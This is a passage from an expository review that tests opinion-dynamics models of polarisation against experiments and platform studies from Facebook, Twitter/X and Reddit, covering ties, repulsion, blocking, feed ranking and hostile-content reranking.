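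That pattern could still make a network look more divided. In the earlier example, 10 extremists write 20 posts each and 90 moderates write one each. If half of the moderates stop posting because of the hostile tone, the extremists' share of posts rises from 69 to 82 per cent, and the remaining moderates see an even more hostile discussion. Oswald and colleagues call this possible process a "spiral of toxicity". Their experiment doesn't demonstrate the full spiral, since the communities were mostly like-minded and very civil, and the perceptions were not assigned at random.

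They did randomly assign two remedies. Paying people $2 for each day they wrote a serious comment made participation more equal, though not by much considering the payment. Reminders to stay civil, combined with Reddit's filters, made no difference to participation. Neither remedy reduced toxicity, which was already low.

### Adding ties to correct the picture

A platform might instead change whom people see. *Quantifying and Minimizing Perception Gap in Social Networks*, by Hemant Gehlot and co-workers, measures the perception gap of a whole network as

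Σᵢ (average opinion that person i sees − average opinion in the network)²

where what a person sees includes her own opinion. If opinions are scattered at random, the people with the fewest contacts contribute the most, since each of them sees the smallest sample.

Communities widen the gap between the opinions people see and those of the whole network. Suppose a network has two large, equal groups with opinions of +1 and −1. If a person has 20 contacts on her own side and five on the other, her contacts' opinions average 0.6 in her direction, although the network's average is 0. If she gains 25 more contacts on her own side, that average rises to 0.8. Extra ties within a side can therefore make people's picture of the network less accurate, even though they leave polarisation unchanged in Chitra and Musco's model.

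Adding a tie changes what only two people see. If somebody at +1 has four contacts who are all at +1, she sees an average of 1, counting her own opinion, and one new contact at −1 brings it down to 0.67. The same tie would hardly affect somebody with a hundred contacts. The best ties therefore tend to join people on opposite sides whose contacts mostly share their opinion, and a badly chosen tie can widen the gap. No fast method can guarantee a set of ties close to the best one in every case. Gehlot and colleagues add the most useful tie, recalculate and repeat. On samples small enough to check, this was almost as good as the optimum.

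Adding 100 ties to each of several real networks shrank the gap by 70 per cent on the Reddit network and 64 per cent on the Twitter network that Chitra and Musco had used, and by 16 to 51 per cent on five others, whose members had random opinions. On a Facebook network, 100 well-chosen ties cut the gap by more than 30 per cent, while suggestions based on shared contacts cut it by less than 5. In *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026) found that such suggestions tended to raise polarisation among simulated users played by language models.

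Adding these ties also raised average disagreement, by 13 per cent on Reddit and 27 per cent on Twitter, because the new contacts disagree. The method works worst where perceptions are most distorted. In artificial networks of 1,000 people split into two opposed communities, 100 new ties reduced the gap by 7 per cent when the communities were weakly separated but by only 2 per cent when strongly separated. The calculation also holds opinions fixed, so it does not account for whether the new contacts would persuade people, repel them or prompt them to unfollow.

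The perception gap, as Gehlot's team defines it, can also miss distorted views. The eight neutral people each hear only one extremist from each side, so the average opinion they see is exactly 0, the same as the network's average. They add nothing to the gap, although the population looks completely polarised to each of them. A platform that minimised the gap would leave their feeds as they are.

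## Do people change their minds as the rules assume?

Experimenters have tested in real people whether contact with an opposing view persuades somebody, repels her or prompts her to cut the tie.

### Pull, push or no effect

Averaging, bounded confidence and repulsion models all predict that people with similar opinions will move closer together. When opinions are far apart, averaging predicts the largest shift towards the other person, bounded confidence predicts no shift, and repulsion predicts a shift away. In 2016 Takács, Flache and Mäs tested these predictions in the two experiments mentioned earlier and found no repulsion.

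In the first study, 89 sociology students at the University of Groningen gave their opinions on 31 issues, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers showed each student another person's opinion on one issue, asked for the student's own opinion again, and repeated this with other issues and people, for 617 exchanges in all. The further apart the two opinions were, the further students moved towards the other person. The fitted curve implies a shift of about 2 points when the opinions were 20 points apart, 10 points when they were 50 apart, and 17 points when they were 80 apart.

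Students who already agreed with the other person moved away by about 4 points on average, but any change by someone who starts at the same opinion is a move away.

The second experiment was designed to make participants dislike their partners. A hundred students interacted in real time with anonymous partners. In 470 of the 850 exchanges, participants first learned whether their partner had cheated them in a game, sent them a stigmatising message or studied a different subject. After seeing the partner's opinion, 33 per cent moved towards it, 58 per cent did not move and 9 per cent moved away. Without the unpleasant information, the figures were 35, 58 and 7 per cent.

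The experiment was a weak test of dislike, because the information lowered the average rating of partners only from 60 to 57 out of 100. Most participants still felt mildly positive about the person they were supposed to dislike. The researchers also kept group identities out of the design, and they accept that these may trigger repulsion. Neither experiment had a comparison group that answered twice without seeing anyone's opinion, so some of the apparent influence may be inconsistency. Someone who hastily answers 95 is likely to give a lower answer the second time, and because most other people's opinions are below 95, this would look like a move towards the opinion she was shown.

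The data also fit bounded confidence poorly. If people ignored distant opinions, the share who kept their opinion would rise with distance. In the second experiment, that share was 75 per cent in the quarter of exchanges where opinions were closest and about 51 per cent in the rest, with no difference between medium and large distances.

Other experiments give less clear results. Starnini and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Chacoma and Zanette, whose participants stated an opinion and their confidence in it over several rounds. Participants most often kept their opinion, less often compromised with another person, and least often adopted that person's opinion. Their response depended on the difference in confidence between the two people, not the distance between their opinions. This is closer to Deffuant's model of confident extremists, in which sure people sway unsure ones, than to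 a threshold on distance. By contrast, a 2021 experiment on wealth redistribution found that people converged more with peers they felt close to. Starnini and colleagues count this in favour of bounded confidence, though feeling close to someone is not quite the same as holding a similar opinion. A 2024 follow-up to the Groningen experiments found weak evidence of repulsion, and only where strong disagreement and ideological difference occurred together.

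The copying rule is also in dispute. In the voter model, an agent's chance of switching equals the share of her contacts who hold the other opinion. Psychologists have proposed raising that share to a power α. If a fifth of her contacts disagree with her, the voter model (α = 1) gives a 20 per cent chance of switching. At α = 0.5 the chance is 45 per cent, which gives small minorities disproportionate influence, and at α = 2 it is 4 per cent. Experiments have supported values of α both above and below 1. According to Starnini and colleagues, the experiments that support lower values typically involve people without strong prior opinions, while those that support higher values involve people who already have a view, as agents in opinion models usually do.

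### A month of opposing tweets

The best-known evidence for repulsion comes from an experiment on Twitter. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. Each day the account retweeted 24 messages from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the opposite political side. Participants could earn up to $18 more in total through weekly quizzes that tested whether they were reading the messages.

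The researchers measured policy views on a ten-question scale from 1 (most liberal) to 7 (most conservative). Republicans offered the liberal account became 0.12 points more conservative than other Republicans. Democrats offered the conservative account became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Bail and colleagues also report an often-quoted, much larger effect of 0.60 points for Republicans who answered every quiz question correctly. Only 53 of the 316 Republicans who received the offer did so, and the larger figure is roughly the original 0.12 scaled up as if the whole effect came from them, not a separate finding. This assumes that the account had no effect on anyone who read it less carefully, including people who got most of the answers right.

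Among the rules in this report, only repulsion directly predicts the Republican result. Extra contact with opponents moderates people under averaging and has at worst no effect under bounded confidence. Biased assimilation doesn't predict a backlash either, because an agent who hears more opposition always ends up less convinced than she otherwise would have been, however heavily she discounts it. But Bail and colleagues could not identify the mechanism or rule out that the accounts simply exposed people to more politics. If that led Republicans to talk more with their own side, the reinforcement models would also predict a shift. The accounts also retweeted prominent figures, who hold more polarised views than ordinary voters, so the result is weak evidence about contact with ordinary opponents.

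Guess and Coppock (2020) trace the idea of such a backlash to a 1944 study of voters by Paul Lazarsfeld and his co-workers, who noticed "several boomerangs" among people who resented what they had read or heard. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting political falsehoods, such as the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, could strengthen people's belief in them. In 2018 Bail and colleagues cited two studies that had failed to replicate findings of this kind. The later study *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side Shows Scarce Boomerang Effects* found little evidence of backlash.

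Bail's result also contrasts with that of a two-month field experiment on Facebook, in which news from the other side reduced affective polarisation. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media and democracy* compares the two and points out that the Facebook experiment used news outlets. Bail's experiment also measured policy views, while the Facebook experiment measured feelings towards the other side, so both results could be right.

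Contact with one's own side has had a clearer effect. Starnini and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Sara Hobolt and her co-workers, who recruited a representative sample in Britain to discuss immigration policy over Zoom. After discussions among like-minded people, participants' opinions became more extreme and their affective polarisation increased. Affective polarisation fell after discussions in mixed groups. Argument exchange and the other reinforcement models predict this pattern, although an hour on Zoom differs a good deal from years of using social media.

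### Whom people follow and whom they block

Adaptive network models assume that people prefer contacts who agree with them. Platform data cannot confirm this, because like-minded ties also have other causes, such as shared neighbourhoods and the platform's own suggestions. Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2020) isolated this preference in *Shared Partisanship Dramatically Increases Social Tie Formation in a Twitter Field Experiment*. They created eight automated accounts that looked like ordinary people and differed only in which party they supported and how strongly. They randomly assigned 842 politically active users to be followed by one of these accounts, and recorded who followed back.

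Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account from their own party as one from the other party, a gap of 9.3 percentage points that implies rates of roughly 14 and 5 per cent. Democrats and Republicans showed the same preference. This preference is therefore a cause of like-minded ties, at least among people who had retweeted Fox News or MSNBC, from whom the researchers drew their sample.

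The experiment gives less support to the particular formulas for homophily. In Baumann's model, the chance of contact falls steadily as opinions move apart, so a Democrat should prefer a mild Republican to a strong one. Mosleh and colleagues gave half of their accounts a candidate's name and campaign banner and the other half only a mild party preference, and found no detectable difference in who followed back. People may be responding to the party label rather than to the distance between opinions. With 842 users and such low follow-back rates, however, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

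People can also refuse a tie outright. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024), in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, repeated the design with about 2,000 users and then with about 4,000, and counted blocks as well as follows. The larger experiment added politically neutral accounts. The differences and ratios that they report imply approximately these rates:

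| Account that followed the user | Followed back | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Own party | 17% | 1.5% |
| Neutral | 12% | 2% |
| Other party | 4.5% | 9% |

Comparison with the neutral accounts shows that avoiding opponents matters at least as much as seeking allies. The follow-back rate was about 7 points lower for opponents than for neutral accounts, and 5 or 6 points higher for allies. Users blocked opponents more than four times as often as they blocked neutral accounts, but they blocked allies and neutral accounts at about the same rate. In a follow-up survey, respondents said a main reason for blocking was to avoid seeing the account's posts.

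This behaviour fits Sasahara's model, in which users drop accounts they disagree with, better than models in which people merely favour similar contacts. It also complicates remedies that add ties between opponents, since some users would block their new contacts. Still, nine in ten users did not block the opposing stranger, and a few followed back, so the preference is a tendency, far from the strict rule in some models.

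### Fitting a whole model

Testing one assumption at a time does not show whether a complete model reproduces a real population. Modellers need both calibration and validation to find that out.

Some researchers have derived the update rule from an experiment. For *Deriving An Opinion Dynamics Model From Experimental Data*, researchers at the University of Limerick asked participants whether they agreed with a statement, and how strongly from 1 to 10, before and after a social interaction. They built the rule from the changes in the answers. *How polarization extends to new topics* (2023) applies the same approach to political groups. Its agents are drawn more strongly towards members of their own group than towards outsiders, with some random variation, and no one repels them. The population could still polarise on a new topic, provided that agents could tell who belonged to which group,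 mostly met their own side and started with slightly different leanings. Calibration can also allow for differences between people. *Predicting Polarization Using Personality Traits* uses a survey experiment with 1,804 people in Germany that imitates a single step of a model. Participants answered questions on traits such as empathy and tolerance of ambiguity, then engaged with content that opposed their views.

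In *Calibrating an Opinion Dynamics Model to Empirical Opinion Distributions and Transitions*, Gestefeld and Lorenz (2023) object that modellers often check only whether a model can produce a broad phenomenon such as polarisation. They instead used surveys of real attitudes to fit one model to both how many people hold each attitude at one time (the distribution) and how individuals move between attitudes (the transitions).

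Transitions matter because the distribution of opinions can stay the same while individuals change their minds. Suppose two surveys a year apart both find 40 people in a hundred on the left, 20 in the middle and 40 on the right. Perhaps nobody moved, or perhaps ten people went from left to right and ten from right to left. The first possibility suggests entrenched camps and the second suggests voters who are easily swayed. Starnini and colleagues report that opinion distributions in the European Social Survey barely change from one survey to the next, although other surveys that follow the same people show that individuals often change their answers.

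Gestefeld and Lorenz found that the model reproduced most of the distributions well and that its agents closely matched individual people. Both results required the model to include motivated cognition, the tendency to accept information more readily when it fits one's existing attitude. This is some of the best support for including biased processing in opinion models. However, the model failed to reproduce people with extreme or neutral attitudes. That is a serious gap for research on polarisation, because people at the ends of the scale contribute most to the variance.

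Luan, Ancona and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, asked whether real networks look as bounded confidence would predict. They used 24 months of replies in a Reddit politics forum, replies about COVID-19 on Twitter, and Twitter follows among people interested in six contentious topics such as abortion and gun control. They scored each user's opinion from 0 to 1. A user's "confidence range" is the distance between the lowest and highest opinions among the people she replies to or follows. If those people are at 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5, the range is 0.3.

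The researchers compared these ranges with those in randomly rewired networks where everybody kept the same number of contacts. The real ranges were narrower, with a moderate difference of about 0.6 standard deviations on Reddit and in the COVID-19 replies. The researchers then counted users whose contacts were closer to them in opinion, on average, than they would be by chance. Chance alone would give 50 per cent, but the figure was between 55 and 58 per cent on Reddit in every month and generally above 60 per cent in the follow networks. Following somebody therefore reflects agreement more than replying does, which makes sense because people also reply to argue.

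The ranges were often lopsided. In the reply networks, users with extreme opinions engaged more with people closer to the mainstream than with people even more extreme. Much of this arises because more people are closer to the mainstream, and randomly rewired networks showed a broadly similar pattern.

These measurements do not test the bounded confidence model's other assumption, that people average the opinions within their range, and Luan and colleagues make no claim about it. They note that an earlier analysis of the same Reddit data over time gave only limited support to bounded-confidence updating. A narrow range also need not reflect a threshold. If the chance of contact simply declined with distance in opinion, as in Baumann's model, contacts would still be closer in opinion than chance predicts. The range may also reflect what the platform showed users or who was around, rather than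 what users would tolerate.

### One outcome, several rules

Even if a model fits the data perfectly, other rules might produce the same data, and then we can't tell from the data which rule is right. Statisticians call this an identification problem. For example, if a survey finds two equal camps that stay at 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 year after year, three models match that result exactly.

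| Rule | Why the camps stay where they are | Effect of more contact between them |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded confidence, threshold 0.4 | Each camp ignores the other | None |
| Friedkin and Johnsen, innate opinions 0 and 1 | A little contact balances the pull of innate opinions | Doubling it moves the camps to 0.29 and 0.71 |
| Repulsion beyond a distance of 0.5 | The camps never meet | They move to 0 and 1 |

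A platform considering whether to show people more opposing posts would get three different forecasts from models that fit the survey equally well. More surveys of the same kind would not help it choose between them.

Real data are not much easier to interpret. When people in France placed themselves between left and right in 2012, there was a large peak in the centre, smaller peaks on each side of it and further peaks at the two ends. Flache and colleagues point out that assimilation would produce the central peak, a similarity bias the side peaks and repulsion the end peaks. But film ratings also peak at the ends, and hostile camps are an unlikely explanation there, so some people may simply like to choose the end of a scale. According to Starnini and colleagues, the voter model can reproduce how vote shares varied between counties in American presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. That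 is a notable success for such a simple model, but it is poor evidence that voters copy a random acquaintance, as the model assumes.

Some researchers estimate thresholds from opinions over time, choosing the threshold that makes the observed changes most probable. Starnini and colleagues list such estimates for both bounded confidence and backfire. This method assumes the rule is correct, so it finds the best threshold for that rule but doesn't show that people follow it. A stronger test would compare rival rules on data not used to fit any of them.

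Errors in measuring opinions make this harder still. Most studies of platforms infer opinions from what users write or whom they follow. Starnini and colleagues warn that methods based on hashtags miss everybody who stays silent, and that text classifiers trained on politically engaged users do much worse on ordinary ones. Such errors can also look like influence. Suppose nobody's opinion changes, but each month's score contains a random error as variable as the real differences between users. A user who scores 0.6 above the average this month will, on average, score 0.3 above it next month, because half of her apparent extremity was error. If her contacts are more moderate than her first score, she will seem to have moved towards them.

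Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by choosing situations where rival rules make different predictions. Flache and colleagues suggest varying the order in which people meet. Under averaging, the order hardly matters. Under repulsion, a group whose members first meet people unlike themselves should split, because the early meetings widen their differences. A group whose members first meet similar people should be more likely to stay together. The test needs only a rough measure of opinion, not the exact distance at which attraction turns into repulsion.

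Another approach is to follow everyone in a small network, such as a school class, and record their friendships and opinions several times. The order of events helps to show whether friends are similar because they chose each other or because they influenced each other. The statistician Tom Snijders and others developed models that simulate both processes and estimate how strong each must be to best match the records. Flache and colleagues report that many such studies have found influence, but that researchers had not yet used them to distinguish averaging from bounded confidence or repulsion.

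### Many models and few tests

Flache and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the field could not reliably explain or predict concrete cases, and that little had changed since a 2009 review reached much the same conclusion. They knew of no research that had measured how wide people's confidence thresholds are, or how much two people's opinions must differ before they push each other further apart. Nor had anyone measured how often people break the bounded-confidence rule, although a few random exceptions are enough to bring the model's opinion clusters back to consensus.

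Part of their explanation is that opinions are hard to measure. In a model, influence may stop at a distance of exactly 0.25, but a survey typically offers ordered answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree", and the gap between them has no definite size. They also warn against generalising results from one setting to another. People influence each other more face to face than through a computer, for instance, so a rule that fails in a laboratory chat could still hold at a family dinner.

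Starnini and colleagues, in a review last updated in 2026, cover much more evidence, including the Twitter and Facebook experiments, the British discussion groups, the 2024 search for repulsion and new methods for estimating thresholds. They still reach a similar conclusion, that data on opinions remain "sparse compared to the abundance of opinion dynamics models". Their list of open controversies still includes whether exposure to opposing views increases or decreases polarisation. They also note that most of the observational research covers Twitter-like platforms and, more recently, Reddit, and that opinions may behave quite differently on a platform such as TikTok, where an algorithm chooses most of what people see.

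## Do real platforms show what the models predict?

Models of filtering assume that users mostly see content from their own side, partly because of how platforms rank it, and that what they see changes their opinions. Researchers have checked the first assumption against platform records, and the second by altering real users' feeds for days or months.

### How one-sided are people's feeds?

In 2015 Facebook researchers Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic measured how much friends, ranking and clicking each narrow what people see. They used data on 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles. If users had received news from random people, about 45 per cent of the stories reaching liberals, and 40 per cent of those reaching conservatives, would have come from the other side. Among stories shared by their friends, the shares were only 24 and 35 per cent.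 Facebook's ranking then made a story from the other side less likely to appear than one from the user's own side, by 8 per cent for liberals and 5 per cent for conservatives. Of the stories that did appear, liberals were 6 per cent less likely to click on one from the other side than on one from their own, and conservatives 17 per cent less likely.

Ranking therefore had less effect than friends, especially for liberals. The researchers' much-quoted conclusion that users' choices matter more than ranking fits the conservatives better than the liberals, for whom ranking had a slightly larger effect than clicking. The figures fit models in which people narrow their own social circles better than they fit Pariser's filter bubble. However, platforms also influence who becomes friends with whom, so users are not solely responsible for the effect of friends.

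Segregation also varies between platforms. In 2021 Matteo Cinelli and colleagues compared more than 100 million pieces of content from Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab on contested topics such as vaccination and abortion. Like-minded clusters dominated interactions on Facebook and Twitter, and news consumption was more segregated on Facebook than on Reddit. The data record how people interacted with posts, but people scroll past far more posts than they react to. This matters because Hartmann and colleagues found that studies of interaction report echo chambers more often than studies of exposure do.

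The best exposure data come from *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), which uses Facebook's records for all 231 million monthly active adult users in the United States. An internal Facebook classifier scored each user from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each page or group got the average score of its audience. The median user received 50.4 per cent of what they saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups and 14.7 per cent from "cross-cutting" ones, which lean the other way. The rest came from sources in between.

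About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and nearly a quarter of users got less than one quarter of their content from such sources. Most people are therefore not in an echo chamber in the strict sense, though few see much content from the other side. Content was classified by its source, so a cousin's holiday photographs count as like-minded if the cousin votes the same way. Political posts made up only about 7 per cent of what the median user saw, but in nearly all the models described so far, every message carries an opinion.

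### Three changes to Facebook during an election

Nyhan and colleagues also ran one of several joint experiments by academics and Meta, Facebook's owner, around the 2020 presidential election. Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis.

From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook ranked content from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a random half of 23,377 consenting users. This applied to everything those sources posted, political or not.

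| Source of the content seen | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Cross-cutting | 20.7% | 27.9% |

Nyhan and colleagues surveyed users after the election on eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. None changed measurably. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 or more on any of them. They also found no effects in the subgroups they examined, such as people with extreme views or little political knowledge.

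The treatment was weaker than it looks in the table. Users in the changed group saw about 71 cross-cutting posts a day instead of 55. If 7 per cent of those were political, as for the typical user, they saw about one extra political post a day from the other side. It is not very surprising that this did not shift their views in either direction. Users also slightly offset the change by reacting to a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw.

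In another of the Meta experiments, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a reverse-chronological one, which shows the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). The experiment included 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users between October and December 2020, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation on issues, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

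People on the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Neither their issue polarisation nor their affective polarisation changed significantly. Removing the ranking therefore did not produce the moderation that a filter-bubble model would predict.

A third experiment removed most reshared posts from people's feeds for three months. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, a summary by a research centre at the University of North Carolina, reports that users saw much less political news and knew less about the news, but their polarisation did not change significantly. In the model by Oliveira and colleagues, described earlier, reposting could determine whether users formed one moderate network or two opposed groups. But in the model everybody reposts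 less at once, whereas in the experiment only a small sample saw fewer reposts and the rest of Facebook was unchanged.

The two-group version of Baumann's model gives a rough idea of how much these null results count against the models. Among sources that lean one way or the other, the treatment by Nyhan's team cut the like-minded share from 72 to 56 per cent. With the same settings as before, two camps whose members have 72 per cent of their contact within the camp hold opinions of about 0.80 and −0.80. If one member's share drops to 56 per cent while everyone else's stays the same, her opinion moves from 0.80 to about 0.23. A sample of 23,377 could not have missed an effect that large.

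But if Facebook supplies only a tenth of the influence on her, and family, colleagues and television supply the rest in the old 72 per cent mixture, she moves only from 0.80 to about 0.75. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that social media supplies a small part of most people's information, and that persuasion is especially hard during a heated election. The results are strong evidence against treating a feed as a person's only source of influence, as most of the models do, but much weaker evidence against the influence rules.

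### What ranking on X promotes

Twitter's ranked feed behaved differently from what the filter models predict. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets from each user's ranked timeline and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as liking, replying or lingering. Participants then rated every tweet in random order, without knowing which timeline it came from.

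The ranked tweets were angrier and more partisan. An earlier version of the paper, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, gives the percentages among political tweets:

| Political tweets | Newest first | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| From the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| From the other side | 11% | 16% |
| Expressing anger | 52% | 62% |
| Hostile to the author's opponents | 38% | 46% |

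Among tweets with a clear side, ranking cut the share from the reader's own side from 81 to 76 per cent, so by that measure the ranked timeline was slightly less of an echo chamber. It was also more hostile, and readers said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own.

Readers rated the political tweets that Twitter's ranking chose lower than those in the chronological timeline. Milli and colleagues therefore built a third timeline from the tweets that each user said they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side, but hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. This timeline is the closest thing in any of the studies to the agreement-maximising filter in the models. Its effect on how readers felt about the two sides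 did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's ranking.

The ratings record how people reacted to one tweet seconds after reading it. The study could not determine whether such reactions add up to a lasting attitude.

A ranking built on engagement may bring opponents into a feed because people argue with them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared 715 American users' own values with the values expressed in their feeds in September and October 2024, using a standard list of 19 basic values such as tradition, caring and personal security. Each comparison gave a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

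Users followed accounts that broadly shared their values (an average correlation of 0.30). The algorithm tended to promote content from those accounts that conflicted with users' values (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a second round of data, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Replies may explain part of the pattern. Users mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. According to code that the company published in 2023, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. At that weight, and ignoring other kinds of engagement, an agreeable post with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 0.5 per cent chance of a reply would score 0.20 + 27 × 0.005 = 0.335. A provoking post from an opponent,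 with a 1 per cent chance of a like and a 3 per cent chance of a reply, would score 0.01 + 27 × 0.03 = 0.82 and rank higher. If the user replied, the algorithm would be more likely to show her similar posts.

Epstein and colleagues present that loop as a possibility and say that no one has yet tested it causally. The evidence on replies is thin. It comes from 961 engagements by 149 people, and only about 65 of those engagements were replies if the share was 6.8 per cent, as it was for engagement overall. The study was also observational and did not measure polarisation.

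However, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, partly confirmed the mechanism. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the reply predictor had contributed most to people seeing "ragebait", meaning posts written to provoke. He said that X no longer favours replies in that way, and that a July 2026 change, which gave more weight to likely replies when the post came from a friend, had cut ragebait about tenfold. If so, a model calibrated on X's 2024 ranking would already be out of date.

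### Taking the hostility out

Researchers outside a platform can change what users see in their browsers without changing the platform's algorithm. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that intercepted the ranked feed on X and reordered it within about three seconds. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

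A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of everything participants saw.

The 1,256 people in the study, all Democrats or Republicans, took part for ten days in the summer of 2024, and their feeds were unchanged for the first three. The two experiments had separate control groups. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, cutting exposure to them by 91 per cent. In the other, it added hostile posts that matched the user's own politics, raising exposure by 23 per cent. The day after the experiment, participants rated the other party on the feeling thermometer.

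People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each change to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. While scrolling, participants who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad, and those who saw more felt angrier and sadder, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. Likes, reposts and time spent did not change significantly.

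These effects are small and imprecise. The confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, which barely excludes zero. Nobody has measured whether the warmth lasts beyond the week, so the comparison with three years describes only the size of the change. The participants also used X on a computer and saw at least some political content, so the effect on a casual user is probably smaller.

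Even so, the result helps explain the Facebook findings. Nyhan's treatment changed whose posts people saw but reduced uncivil content only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of views. Piccardi's team kept people's sources the same and removed nearly all the hostile posts. If thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of around 20 degrees, the two-degree effect is 0.1 standard deviations, several times larger than any effect Nyhan's team estimated for affective polarisation. The tone of posts seems to affect people's feelings about opponents more than the share of posts from each side does, although the studies also differ in platform, year and length.

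In the second experiment, the hostile posts that made people feel colder toward their opponents came from their own side. Repulsion from opponents can't explain this, because those participants weren't exposed to more opponents. The effect looks more like reinforcement, except that the posts strengthened a feeling about a group rather than a position on an issue.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

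*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking algorithm. In 2023 users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. About three quarters had been on the ranked feed before, so the experiment switched the algorithm off for some people and on for others.

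Switching off the ranked feed did not change political attitudes, but switching it on moved people to the right on several current questions. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Across all such questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the ranked feed on or off did not change affective polarisation or party loyalty.

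Feeds collected from several hundred users suggest a likely reason. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1 per cent against 14.6), more posts from political activists, and far fewer from news organisations (11.3 per cent against 26.7). The share of liberal posts was only slightly higher (33.0 per cent against 32.0). Among the opinion models, the closest parallel is Perra and Rocha's, in which a platform promotes one view to everybody and shifts the average opinion without splitting the population.

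The parallel is imperfect because the movement seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed, though the sample is too small to establish this. If this is right, the average moved and the gap between the parties on those issues also widened a little. A feeling thermometer cannot detect that wider gap because it measures feelings towards the parties, which stayed the same.

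The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off is more interesting for modellers. People who moved to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. In their chronological feeds, which show only followed accounts, the share of posts from conservative accounts was then 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it, so much of its effect remains.

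Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the chronological feed had no effect on Facebook's users. By 2020, years of ranked feeds had already shaped those users' friends, pages and groups, which are the ties in an adaptive network. The team can't rule out another explanation, that people who choose a chronological feed differ in personality from those who accept the default and react differently to the same content. The study's results on switching the ranked feed on come from only the 1,206 participants who began on the chronological feed.

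Milli found that ranked tweets made readers feel worse about opponents, but Gauthier found that seven weeks of ranking did not change affective polarisation. Both findings could hold if the momentary reactions fade. The change in what people saw may also have been too small to affect polarisation, because ranking raised the share of hostile political tweets by only 8 points, whereas the extension removed almost all of them.

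### The modelled filter and the real one

In the models by Chitra and Musco and by Sîrbu and colleagues, the platform makes contact less likely as opinions move apart. The evidence from Twitter fits a different pattern, in which users have a high chance of seeing posts they agree with, a lower chance of seeing posts with moderately different opinions, and a higher chance again of seeing posts from opponents who provoke a reply.

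The effect of such a curve depends on the influence rule. For example, a person may hold an opinion of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agreeable feed shows her posts at 0.6 and 0.8, while a provoking feed replaces the post at 0.6 with one at 0. Her total shift is the sum of the shifts from the two posts. Under averaging and bounded confidence, each post that influences her moves her half the distance toward it. The last row uses the repulsive rule described earlier.

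| Rule | After the agreeable feed | After the provoking feed |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Bounded confidence, threshold 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Repulsive influence | 0.70 | 0.88 |

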